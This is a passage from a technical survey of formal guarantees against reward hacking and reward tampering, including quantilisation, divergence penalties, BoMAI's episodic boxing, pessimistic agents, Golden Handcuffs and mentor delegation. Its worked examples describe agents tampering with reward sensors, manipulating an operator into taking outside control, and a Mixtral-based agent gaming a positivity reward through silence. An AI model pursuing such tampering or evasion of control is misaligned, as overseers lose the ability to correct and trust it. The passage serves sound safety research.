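The paper's more useful result limits the size of the disagreement. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, which is also the largest possible return. Let d be the model's error, meaning the largest difference between the real and predicted probabilities of any event that could follow any action in any state. An earlier theorem, the simulation lemma, shows that a policy's real and predicted returns differ by at most

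$$B = H - \frac{H}{1 + (H-1)\,d}$$

Suppose reality favours one policy by more than ε and the model favours another by more than ε. Adding the two gaps gives more than 2ε, but they can come only from errors in the two predicted returns, which total at most 2B. So no such pair exists if B ≤ ε. Solving for H gives the longest safe horizon:

$$H \le \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/d}}{2}$$

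With a model error of 0.001, B is about 0.09 at a horizon of 10, 9 at a horizon of 100, and 500 at a horizon of 1,000. That last figure is half the total reward the agent could earn. A two-state example in the paper reaches the bound exactly, so nobody can tighten it without further assumptions.

However, d measures the model's worst error anywhere. A model that is accurate in every room but wrong about what happens when the robot opens its own casing may have d close to 1, and the safe horizon is then barely more than one step. An agent considering tampering for the first time relies on the part of its model that it has had no chance to check.

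### Choosing at random from the better options

The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation in 2016 as a way to make an agent optimise less. The agent starts with a trusted distribution β over actions, such as the choices competent people would make. It ranks the actions by score and keeps the top fraction q, measured by their probability under β. It then picks one of these at random, with probability proportional to β.

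Each action that the agent keeps has a probability of β(a)/q, and every other action has a probability of zero. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be zero but not negative. Then

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_{a\ \text{kept}} \frac{\beta(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_{a} \beta(a)\,c(a)$$

The right-hand side is the expected harm under the trusted distribution, multiplied by 1/q. If one in a million plans drawn from that distribution interferes with the reward sensor, an agent that samples from the top 1 per cent has at most a one in ten thousand chance of choosing such a plan. This is the worst case, in which every tampering plan scores in the top 1 per cent. The score does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds however wrong the score is.

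A smaller q brings higher scores but a weaker guarantee, and as q approaches zero the agent becomes an ordinary maximiser. If the agent quantilises separately at each of T steps, the harm can grow by a factor of $1/q^T$. With q at 1 per cent, three steps raise the bound on a one-in-a-million risk to 1, which gives no protection. The agent therefore has to sample whole plans to keep the bound at a single factor of 1/q.

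### A bound for corrupt rewards

In 2017, Everitt and colleagues adapted quantilisation to the corrupt-reward MDP. From here, q is the number of states, out of |S|, that may be corrupt. The other assumptions are the favourable ones of Theorem 16, including that, for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ.

The quantilising agent explores until it has seen every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Call the number of these states n. At most q of them are corrupt, and in the worst case those have a true reward of 0. The rest have a true reward of at least δ, so the agent's expected true reward per step is at least

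$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{n}\right)$$

By assumption, at least (1 − δ)|S| states have a true reward of δ or more. Corruption may hide some of them from the agent, but a corrupt state that hides its high reward is not also luring the agent with a false one, so it is safe to put (1 − δ)|S| in place of n. The designers now choose δ. A high threshold means better states but fewer of them, so that corrupt states make up a larger share. The best compromise is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}$, and since no policy can earn more than 1 per step, the long-run regret per step is at most

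$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

Suppose 10 of 10,000 states may be corrupt. The threshold is then about 0.968, at least 316 states have a true reward that high, and the regret is at most about 0.06. An agent that chose the highest observed reward could lose nearly 1 unit of true reward per step.

This is Taylor's bound with a trusted distribution that gives every state the same probability. A state picked at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of being corrupt. Keeping only the top 3.16 per cent of states multiplies that chance by about 32, to 3.2 per cent. The agent stays in whichever state it picks, so nearly all agents do well, but about one in 32 may earn nothing forever. The regret of 0.06 is an average over all of them.

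Random choice helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones that a maximiser prefers. It would achieve nothing if corruption were scattered at random. Everitt and colleagues speculate that in the boat race, where circling scored only about 20 per cent more than winning, a quantilising agent could give up that 20 per cent and choose from a large range of winning policies. They also suggest that hijacking the reward channel may take such a deliberate series of actions that few high-scoring policies do it.

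The guarantee depends on how the designers divide the world into states. If each camera image is a separate state, a single shower could count as thousands of corrupt states.

### Why other kinds of randomness do not help

Many ordinary algorithms already act at random some of the time. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action it values most but occasionally picks one at random. A softmax agent can take any action but is more likely to take those with higher estimated values. Everitt and colleagues use a small example to show that neither method has a comparable guarantee.

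In one example, an agent has 100 actions to choose from. One leads to an honest state with an observed and true reward of 0.99. The other 99 lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A softmax agent chooses the honest action with a probability below 1 per cent, since every other action looks slightly better. An ε-greedy agent reaches the honest state only when it acts at random, and then with a probability of 1 in 100. Both agents spend more than 99 per cent of their time in the corrupt state. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.5 chooses between the two states rather than among the 100 actions, so it has an even chance of settling in the honest one.

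Sampling from high-scoring policies can fail in the same way, because thousands of policies may all get their reward from one corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore give a general version for environments where the agent cannot earn reward by staying put. A state's contribution to a policy is the long-run share of time that the policy spends there, multiplied by the observed reward. A set of m states supports a policy at level δ if each of them contributes at least δ/m. The agent finds policies with separate supporting sets that cover as many states as possible. It picks one of the covered states at random and follows the policy which that state supports. If n states are covered, the regret per step is at most

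$$1 - \delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{n}\right)$$

The formula is the same as before, but δ may now have to be very small. The contributions of a supporting set add up to at least δ, but to no more than the share of time the policy spends in those states. If a robot spends nine steps in ten walking between rewarding places, δ is at most 0.1 and the bound on regret is at least 0.9. The bound is weak partly because it compares the policy with a perfect reward of 1 at every step. If no policy can earn more than 0.1 per step, regret cannot exceed 0.1, but the bound is still at least 0.9.

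The general agent is also theoretical, because it has to estimate the value of every fixed policy, and even a grid with 25 squares and five actions has about 3 × 10¹⁷ deterministic policies.

### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

A more practical method lets the agent optimise the proxy but subtracts a penalty for behaving differently from a reference policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base a bound on this method. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it seems to track the true reward in the behaviour the designers have in mind, so they require a positive correlation ρ between the two rewards over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards may differ by any amount.

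They define reward hacking as a policy optimised for the proxy earning less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The robot's kitchen-only proxy shows the difference, because its best policy earns at least as much true reward as any reference policy and so does not count as reward hacking under the looser definition.

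Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that policy π spends in state s taking action a, which they call its occupancy measure. The χ² divergence measures how far this is from the reference policy's:

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

Let R be the true reward, $\tilde R$ the proxy, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ their standard deviations under the reference policy. J(π, R) is now the average reward under $\mu_\pi$. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that any policy which avoids everything the reference policy never does satisfies

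$$\frac{J(\pi,R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The inequality follows from splitting the proxy into two parts. Measured in standard deviations, the proxy equals ρ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. The policy's gain in proxy reward is therefore ρ times its gain in true reward plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times its gain from the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy that shifts the occupancy measure by a given χ² can gain at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the error, and substituting this limit and rearranging gives the bound.

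To see how the bound behaves, suppose that ρ is 0.9 and the proxy rewards follow a bell curve under the reference policy. Suppose also that the agent can restrict itself to the highest-scoring part of the reference policy's behaviour, as a quantiliser would.

| Part of the reference behaviour kept | χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Top 20% | 4 | 1.40 | 0.59 |
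| Top 10% | 9 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| Top 1% | 99 | 2.67 | −1.86 |

Both gains are in standard deviations. The proxy gain keeps rising as the agent becomes more selective, but the guaranteed gain peaks and then falls sharply. At a correlation of 0.8, the guaranteed gain for the top 10 per cent is already slightly negative.

The bound suggests that the agent should maximise

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

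The reference policy has a guaranteed gain of zero, so the policy that maximises this expression cannot do worse than the reference policy in true reward, though it might do no better. The designers also need to know ρ, which they can estimate only by measuring the true reward on at least some of the reference policy's behaviour.

Developers of language models usually apply a different penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy is than the reference policy to behave in a given way, averaged over the new policy's behaviour. The logarithm keeps the penalty small even for behaviour that is very rare under the reference policy. If a policy spends half its time in a state where the reference policy spends one step in a million, the KL divergence is only about 6, whereas χ² is about 250,000 and its square root is 500.

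Because of the same weakness, a KL limit gives a weaker guarantee than quantilisation. Quantilisation limits how much more likely any single plan can become, while a KL limit applies only to the average across plans. For example, sampling from the top 1 per cent of a trusted distribution gives a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, and raises the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to at most one in ten thousand. Another policy with the same divergence could cause that harm with a probability of about 38 per cent.

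Laidlaw and colleagues also object that the usual penalty compares actions and ignores the states they lead to. In a simulation of diabetes care, one policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step. Its actions stayed close to the reference policy's, but it took patients far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost all penalties based only on actions cannot support a general lower bound on true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single response, penalties based on actions and penalties based on states are the same.

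In tests, their χ² penalty on occupancy did better than the usual KL penalty on actions. One test was a gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes and can stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The reference policy earned a true reward of 5.86, and optimising the proxy freely cut this to 2.35. The true reward was 6.33 with the best KL penalty and 9.17 with the best χ² penalty. In the diabetes simulation, the KL penalty did not improve on the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues reported each method at the penalty strength that gave the most true reward, which designers could not identify without measuring true reward. They also had to train a second network to estimate the occupancy divergence, so the theorem's guarantee does not strictly cover the trained policies.

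### When the reference policy is a prediction

All these guarantees assume that the reference policy is safe. In practice, it is often a model trained to predict what trusted people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that a KL penalty to such a model gives much less protection than it seems to.

Suppose the trusted people never tamper, and the model that imitates them gives tampering a probability of 1 per cent. The imitation is close to the people by the usual measure, and an agent that copies it exactly incurs no KL penalty. Yet the agent's KL divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes does something they never do.

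Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator ξ, which has the same kind of prior as AIXI and so favours models with short programs. Any model of the trusted people can be altered so that it behaves as before until some event E first happens, such as the first power cut in the building, and pursues near-maximal reward from then on. Until E happens, both models predict the data equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weight unchanged, just as honest work could not separate the proximal model from the distal one. The altered model is longer only by the instructions for recognising E and finding a high-scoring policy.

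Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies x. For any target value v below the best achievable, Cohen and colleagues show that once E occurs, some policy exceeds v at a total KL cost, in bits, of at most about

$$K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big) + c$$

Here U is the agent's objective, h is its history so far, and c is a small constant. The third term is hard to interpret, but the target can often be adjusted to make it small. A reward total is a very simple objective, so the sum of the terms is small whenever E is easy to describe. If that sum is 20 bits, a lifetime KL limit of 20 bits allows the agent to switch to near-maximal reward with certainty, however well the people behaved.

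More training data raises the safe limit on KL divergence very slowly. The amount of data doesn't appear in the bound, and it matters only because more data leaves fewer simple events that are yet to occur. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They tested part of the argument using the language model Mixtral as both the reference policy and a simulated student. An agent trained from Mixtral played the teacher and received reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. With a KL limit of 20 nats for the whole conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the agent used much of the limit early on to establish a pattern of mutual silence, which then added almost no further KL divergence as it continued. With a limit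 of 10 nats, the agent showed a weaker version of the same behaviour. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original model's teaching above the 10-nat agent's in about 85 per cent of cases and above the 20-nat agent's in about 89 per cent.

A limit of 10 nats is loosely equivalent to a pattern that appears once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that silent teachers are even that common in the training data. The result supports their claim that an agent can amplify simple behaviour that the imitated people would not show while staying within a small limit, but it does not test whether maximal reward is simple to pursue. The theorem's imitator is also an idealisation, like AIXI, and nobody knows how closely real networks resemble it.

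Limiting total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability, instead of KL divergence would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit only the actions that maximise the flawed objective become more likely, even if the reference policy is the trusted people themselves. They instead propose a pessimistic imitator that asks for help when its plausible models differ.

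The argument also applies to quantilisation, but less strongly. If the imitator assigns a takeover a probability of one in a million, sampling from its top 1 per cent raises this to at most one in ten thousand, while a KL limit of 20 bits would allow a takeover to become certain. But if the altered models needed only ten extra bits, the imitator could assign a takeover a probability of about one in a thousand, and the quantiliser's limit would be about 10 per cent.

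### Limiting what the agent can do

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain for a highly capable agent to maximise it safely. They compare such an agent with an uninformed policy, chosen without knowledge of the environment or the true reward. For example, an untrained robot that falls over and lies still is useless but does little damage, while a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward function may rearrange the world to increase that reward.

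Let V† be the lowest acceptable expected true reward, and let b be a benchmark for what an agent achieves by maximising an arbitrary reward function, equal to its mean true reward plus half a standard deviation. Let p be the largest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. If the capable agent is to reach V†, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

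$$\frac{1}{p}\left(V^\dagger \log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{b} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-b}\right)$$

With V† at 0.5 and b at 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designers must supply about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. The factor 1/p arises because the designers do not know which good outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to identify enough good outcomes to include a possible one. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger totals in realistic cases.

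The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about whether the next one is. An extension allows perfect generalisation within known groups of outcomes but none between groups. Human values surely have more structure than this, so the number of bits needed could be much smaller.

Their theorem on limiting capability asks what a proxy with little information can still achieve. The agent starts from $P_0$, a uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies, and balances the proxy against its KL divergence from that distribution. The optimal compromise has a simple form:

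$$P_\lambda(\pi) \propto P_0(\pi)\,e^{\lambda \hat f(\pi)}$$

Here $\hat f(\pi)$ is the policy's expected proxy reward and λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the proxy, and as λ grows it approaches pure maximisation of $\hat f$ over the policies that $P_0$ includes. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any positive number of bits, some proxy with at most that much information lets the agent do better than the best uninformed policy at some λ above zero. The theorem requires finite sets of policies and outcomes, and a positive probability that the starting policies differ in true value.

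In the proof, the proxy is the true reward multiplied by a small number η, plus independent random noise. Reducing η makes the information as small as desired. As λ rises from zero, the agent's expected true reward initially grows at a positive rate, equal to η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. If two equally likely starting policies are worth 0.4 and 0.6 and η is 0.1, that rate is 0.001 per unit of λ.

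Marklund and colleagues prove that a suitable proxy and amount of optimisation pressure exist. This is weaker than their conclusion that constraining capability by the right amount averts catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, because the theorem does not establish that the designers' own proxy is suitable, how much pressure is safe, or that the improvement is large enough to matter. If the proxy were the negative of the true reward plus the same noise, even slight pressure would make the agent worse. Limiting capability therefore helps only if the proxy and the true reward broadly agree about the policies near the starting point, which Laidlaw and colleagues also require, in the form of a positive correlation.

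## Guarantees from pessimism, mentors and short episodes

Penalties and quantilisation hold an agent back from the highest-scoring plans, but the agent still expects as much reward from tampering as before. Designers can instead change that expectation by ending each episode before outside influence could affect the agent's reward. They can also make the agent expect the worst from anything untried and let a trusted mentor act when the agent is in doubt.

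### Ending the episode first

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode.

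Even if BoMAI could persuade the operator to go out and take control of the building on its behalf, it would gain nothing, because the episode's rewards would already be settled by the time the operator left the room. *MONA* applies a related idea to language models. BoMAI also plans with the single most probable model of the world, so unlike the agent with the camera, it never gives up reward to find out which of two models is right.

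BoMAI learns from a human mentor, a different person from the operator, who sometimes takes over for a whole episode. The more information BoMAI expects to gain from such an episode, the more likely it is to hand over control. Since it starts with a finite amount to learn, the probability of a handover falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI's expected reward per episode eventually at least matches the mentor's.

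The argument so far has a gap, because the episode's rewards are settled only in the sense that a computer has stored them, and somebody could alter its memory later. BoMAI might therefore adopt a model in which its reward is whatever a certain memory cell holds after the operator has left. If nobody has ever altered the memory, this model fits the past as well as the true model does, just as the proximal and distal models of the camera fit the past equally well. An agent that planned with it would have a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that changes the cell.

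### A prior that penalises memory

To close the gap, Cohen and colleagues use a prior that favours models in which the outside world stands still during an episode. Each model is a program that runs in two phases. Between episodes it has unlimited memory. During an episode, while it turns actions into rewards, it has only ℓ cells of working memory. The prior weight of a model shrinks with ℓ:

$$w(\nu) \propto b^{\ell}, \qquad 0 < b < 1$$

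The true model doesn't need to compute what happened outside the room until the episode is over, because nothing outside affects the room before then. A model in which the reward depends on outside consequences has to compute them before it can produce the reward, which should take more memory.

The proof depends on this last claim, which Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption. They define a model as benign if the reward it predicts matches some feature of the world that does not depend on the outside effects of the current episode's actions. The assumption is that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than the true model. Their Theorem 5 then states that

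$$\lim_{b \to 0} P(\text{from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign model}) = 1$$

The proof combines three facts:

- BoMAI's most probable model eventually predicts the results of its own behaviour accurately.
- If b is small enough, that model probably also ends up using no more memory than the true one.
- By the assumption, any model that is both accurate and this small is benign.

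The second fact follows from comparing the true model with all the larger models combined. The chance that the larger models repeatedly out-predict the true one by a factor of c, however long the agent runs, is at most 1/c. If the prior gives the true model 100 times the larger models' combined weight, there is at most a 1 per cent chance that BoMAI keeps returning to larger models indefinitely.

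This protection can make learning slow. Suppose a model's prior weight is $b^\ell$ times a separate weight for its program, and the true program's weight is one in a million. The factor of 100 then requires b to be about 10⁻⁸. Each extra memory cell divides a model's prior by 100 million, so a wrong model that is one cell smaller can keep a higher posterior weight than an otherwise equal true model until the evidence against it reaches 100 million to one.

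The evidence for the Space Requirements Assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at agents with above-median scores on the public OpenAI Gym leaderboard and found that memory use increased with the size of the environment. This fits the assumption, but the proof requires every accurate model that is not benign to be larger than the true one, and a single exception would invalidate the proof.

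The theorem also doesn't cover tampering inside the room. BoMAI still gains reward by persuading the operator to enter a 1 for a wrong but convincing answer. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can discover the fault and try again. For example, after one bad answer, a team could ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal.

The guarantee gives no time by which BoMAI's model becomes benign. A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), offers only informal arguments about what BoMAI does before then.

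### Traps and the need for a mentor

Many tasks don't fit into short episodes in a sealed room. An agent with one long life may fall into a trap, a state in which it permanently loses a large share of its future reward. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions. In one world, action a yields a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In another world, the actions are swapped. The agent can't tell which world it is in until it acts, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them.

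*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Most regret bounds avoid it by assuming that the environment has no traps or that it resets. Others ignore the harm from past mistakes, so an agent that has entered Hell counts as successful because all its actions are now equally good. Kosoy adds that algorithms with good regret that ignores past mistakes eventually enter every trap they encounter if they cover general enough environments.

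A mentor can provide the missing knowledge by acting. The mentor only has to know something safe to do, which is easier than recognising every dangerous plan an agent might propose.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine a mentor with an agent that plans for the worst case. The agent ranks its models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fixed fraction β. With weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.07 and 0.03 and a β of 0.95, it keeps the first three. Call this set $\mathcal{M}^\beta$. The agent then follows the policy whose value is highest in the worst of these models:

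$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu$$

In the camera example with 1,001 steps, the proximal model had a weight of 0.1. At a β of 0.95, the agent keeps both models. In the worst case, testing and then committing yields 800 and working throughout yields 800.8, so the agent leaves the camera alone. Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument informally and say that it does not settle the matter. The argument fails, for instance, if the proximal model has a weight of 0.99, because the agent then discards the distal model and tampers.

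A pessimistic agent rarely tries anything new, so it learns from the mentor. At each step it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve if both were right. If that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if every policy has a worst-case value of 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, the agent's value is at least the mentor's and the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero.

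Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet. It assumes that the agent's models include every world computable within some budget of time and memory, that the true world μ is one of them, and that checking for E also fits within the budget. The proof uses a "doom" model $\mu_E$, which matches the true world until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. Let $c_E$ be the prior weight of this model divided by that of the true one. Then

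$$P(\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

As long as E has not happened, the two models make the same predictions, so their relative weight stays at $c_E$. If the doom model's weight exceeds 1 − β, the set must include it. Causing E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either finds something better or defers to the mentor. The doom model could drop out only if the true model's weight fell very low, and the chance that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c.

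Suppose the true world has a prior weight of 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001. Keeping the risk at 1 per cent then requires a β of 0.9999999. A long period of mentor-led experience before the agent starts to act can raise the true world's weight and so lower the required β. At a weight of 0.5, a β of 0.999995 is enough.

A similar construction made the KL penalty fail, but here it helps by making the agent cautious, because past data cannot rule out a disaster after a new event.

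The pessimistic agent can still outperform its mentor. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which yields a reward of 1, and tails, which yields 1/2. At every level of pessimism, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. They also expect such agents to surpass human mentors at most tasks, because people often miss patterns that their observations make 99 per cent certain. But this argument is informal, and the only general theorem on performance is the comparison with the mentor.

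### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar effect with an agent that maximizes ordinary expected reward. The true environment gives only rewards between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain little from a new strategy but still considers rewards as low as −L possible.

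Suppose L is 99 and the agent earns 0.9 a step. A new scheme would pay 1 a step but might pay −99 instead, with probability p. The agent declines if

$$(1-p) - 99p < 0.9$$

which means p > 0.001. It therefore turns down the scheme if it puts the chance of −99 above 0.1 per cent. If the worst reward in its prior were 0, it would decline only at a probability above 10 per cent.

At most steps the agent follows the policy with the highest expected reward under its Bayes mixture. A mentor takes over in two situations:

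- The safety trigger applies when the agent's expected value is −1 or lower. A mentor chooses the next action, and the agent then checks again.
- The random trigger applies at step t with probability $t^{-1/3}$. The agent picks one of its mentors at random and follows that mentor for $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps, where γ is the discount factor.

The random trigger lets the agent learn what the mentors can achieve. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the share of steps it hands to mentors shrinks towards zero, but the decline can be very slow. With a γ of 0.99, mentors still control about 70 per cent of steps around the millionth step and 26 per cent around the billionth.

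Their Theorem 1 compares the agent with its best mentor. All values are discounted averages of reward, so they lie between 0 and 1 in the true environment. Let $g_t$ be the amount by which the best mentor's value at step t exceeds the agent's, or 0 if it does not. The comparison covers every mentor that the agent picks with probability at least ε. Write H for the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) and D for $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, where $w_\mu$ is the prior weight of the true environment. Over the first T steps, the expected sum of the squared gaps $g_t^2$ is at most the total of these amounts:

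| Source of the loss | Most it can add |
|---|---|
| Periods under randomly chosen mentors | $\tfrac{1}{4}H\,T^{2/3}\ln T + 12H^2(L+1)^2\,T^{1/3}$ |
| The safety trigger | $8D\,H^3 L(L+1)^2$ |
| Learning what the mentors' policies lead to | $4D\,(L+2)^2\,T^{2/3}/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Following each mentor for a limited time, which may miss later rewards | $6(L+1)^2\,T^{2/3}$ |

Ignoring the logarithm, the bound on the total grows as T^(2/3), so the average squared gap shrinks towards zero. Because the bound is on squared gaps, it limits the sum of the gaps only to about T^(5/6). The constants are also large. The squared gaps can never total more than T, so the bound is informative only once it falls below T. With one mentor, L = 99, γ = 0.99 and a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ on the true environment, that takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ steps. The agent may do much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee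 it.

Theorem 1 uses the rewards the agent observes. It also compares the agent with each mentor starting from the situation the agent has already reached, so an agent in Hell would again have no regret. Protection against disasters therefore has to come from the safety theorem.

### Measuring novelty with stopping programs

The safety theorem needs a measure of how new a situation is. Imagine a program that reads the agent's history from the beginning and halts at one particular moment. "Halt at the first power cut" is a short program, while picking out an unremarkable moment on an ordinary afternoon usually takes a long one. The stopping complexity of a history x is the length in bits of the shortest program that halts exactly at its end. The stopping probability adds up all such programs, giving more weight to shorter ones:

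$$K_{\text{stop}}(x) = \min\{|p| : p \text{ halts exactly at the end of } x\}, \qquad M_{\text{stop}}(x) = \sum_{p \text{ halts there}} 2^{-|p|}$$

$M_{\text{stop}}$ is large when the moment has a simple description, whether by date or by event. Step 1,000,000 therefore counts as fairly new just because its number is easy to specify.

Ebtekar and Cohen give the agent a universal prior like AIXI's. For every stopping program, this prior includes models that predict the world normally until the program halts and then give −L forever. Together, they make the probability of permanent disaster from the present moment at least $2^{-k}M_{\text{stop}}$, where k is the fixed length of the instructions that join the two parts. The best policy's value is therefore at most

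$$1 - (L+1)\,2^{-k}M_{\text{stop}}$$

If $M_{\text{stop}}$ is at least $2^{k+1}/(L+1)$, this is at most −1, and a mentor takes over. The same calculation applies to the moment just after an action, so the optimising policy never takes an action that would make the situation this new.

In terms of events, let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that recognises E. For some constant C, if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

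then the optimising policy never causes E before a mentor has done so. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee holds only with high probability and weakens if the true world has a low prior weight. This one has neither weakness.

The drawback is the size of L, which doubles with each extra bit in the description of E. The T^(2/3) terms in Theorem 1 grow roughly with L², so doubling L means about 64 times as many steps before the bound becomes informative.

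The safety trigger itself stays rare. Over the agent's whole life, the expected number of steps at which it applies is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

or about 686,000 with the numbers above.

### Delegating to an advisor

These agents are guaranteed only to match their mentors. Kosoy proves a bound on regret against the best possible policy, but for a much narrower class of problems. The agent has N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes a finite MDP and how an advisor would behave in it, and all share the same known reward function. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take a long-term optimal action with probability above some ε, but may otherwise choose poorly.

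The agent uses a form of posterior sampling. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If not, it delegates the choice and learns from what the advisor does. It also discards hypotheses that become too improbable. With rewards scaled so that regret lies between 0 and 1, the regret in every one of the N worlds is at most of order

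$$(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

The agent delegates about $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ times. If the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100 million steps, $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ is 0.01 and $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ is 100. These figures leave out a constant that grows as $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. For a hundred hypotheses, $N^{3/2}$ is 1,000, so the approach is far from handling the countless models in a universal prior.

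Kosoy's 2019 theorem doesn't cover tampering, because it assumes the agent knows the reward function. An earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), allows for corrupt states, in which both the reward signal and the advisor become unreliable. The bound keeps its $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ form if the advisor never leads the agent from a sound state into a corrupt one, if sound states always offer a nearly optimal action that avoids corruption, and if the hypotheses agree about rewards wherever they consider the state sound. The proof treats corruption as a trap where the reward is 0 forever. A robot with such an advisor would stay out of the shower because, under some hypothesis it had not ruled out, the advisor would never go in.

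Kosoy concedes that the requirements on the advisor are unrealistic for humans, since the advisor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe.

| Agent | Standard of comparison | Speed of learning | What it avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoMAI | A human mentor | No rate proved | Plans that rely on outside influence, eventually |
| Pessimistic agent | One mentor | No rate proved | Being first to cause an event that is cheap to check, with high probability |
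| Golden Handcuffs | The best of several mentors | Squared gaps total about T^(2/3) | Being first to cause an event with a short description |
| Kosoy's delegating agent | The best possible policy | Regret of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) | Traps and corrupt states, with high probability |

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how much help an agent needs from a mentor. They treat each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the overall chance is the product of the payoffs. They prove that in general an algorithm either keeps asking its mentor or almost certainly causes a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that would be learnable if mistakes were harmless, both the regret and the rate of asking can fall to zero.

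### What the guarantees cost

The mentors have to be safe even when they inherit a difficult situation, like a driver who takes the wheel in the middle of a skid. Ebtekar and Cohen note that each mentor inherits the past actions of the other policies, and that researchers still need to study whether mentors can reliably avoid bad events under those conditions.

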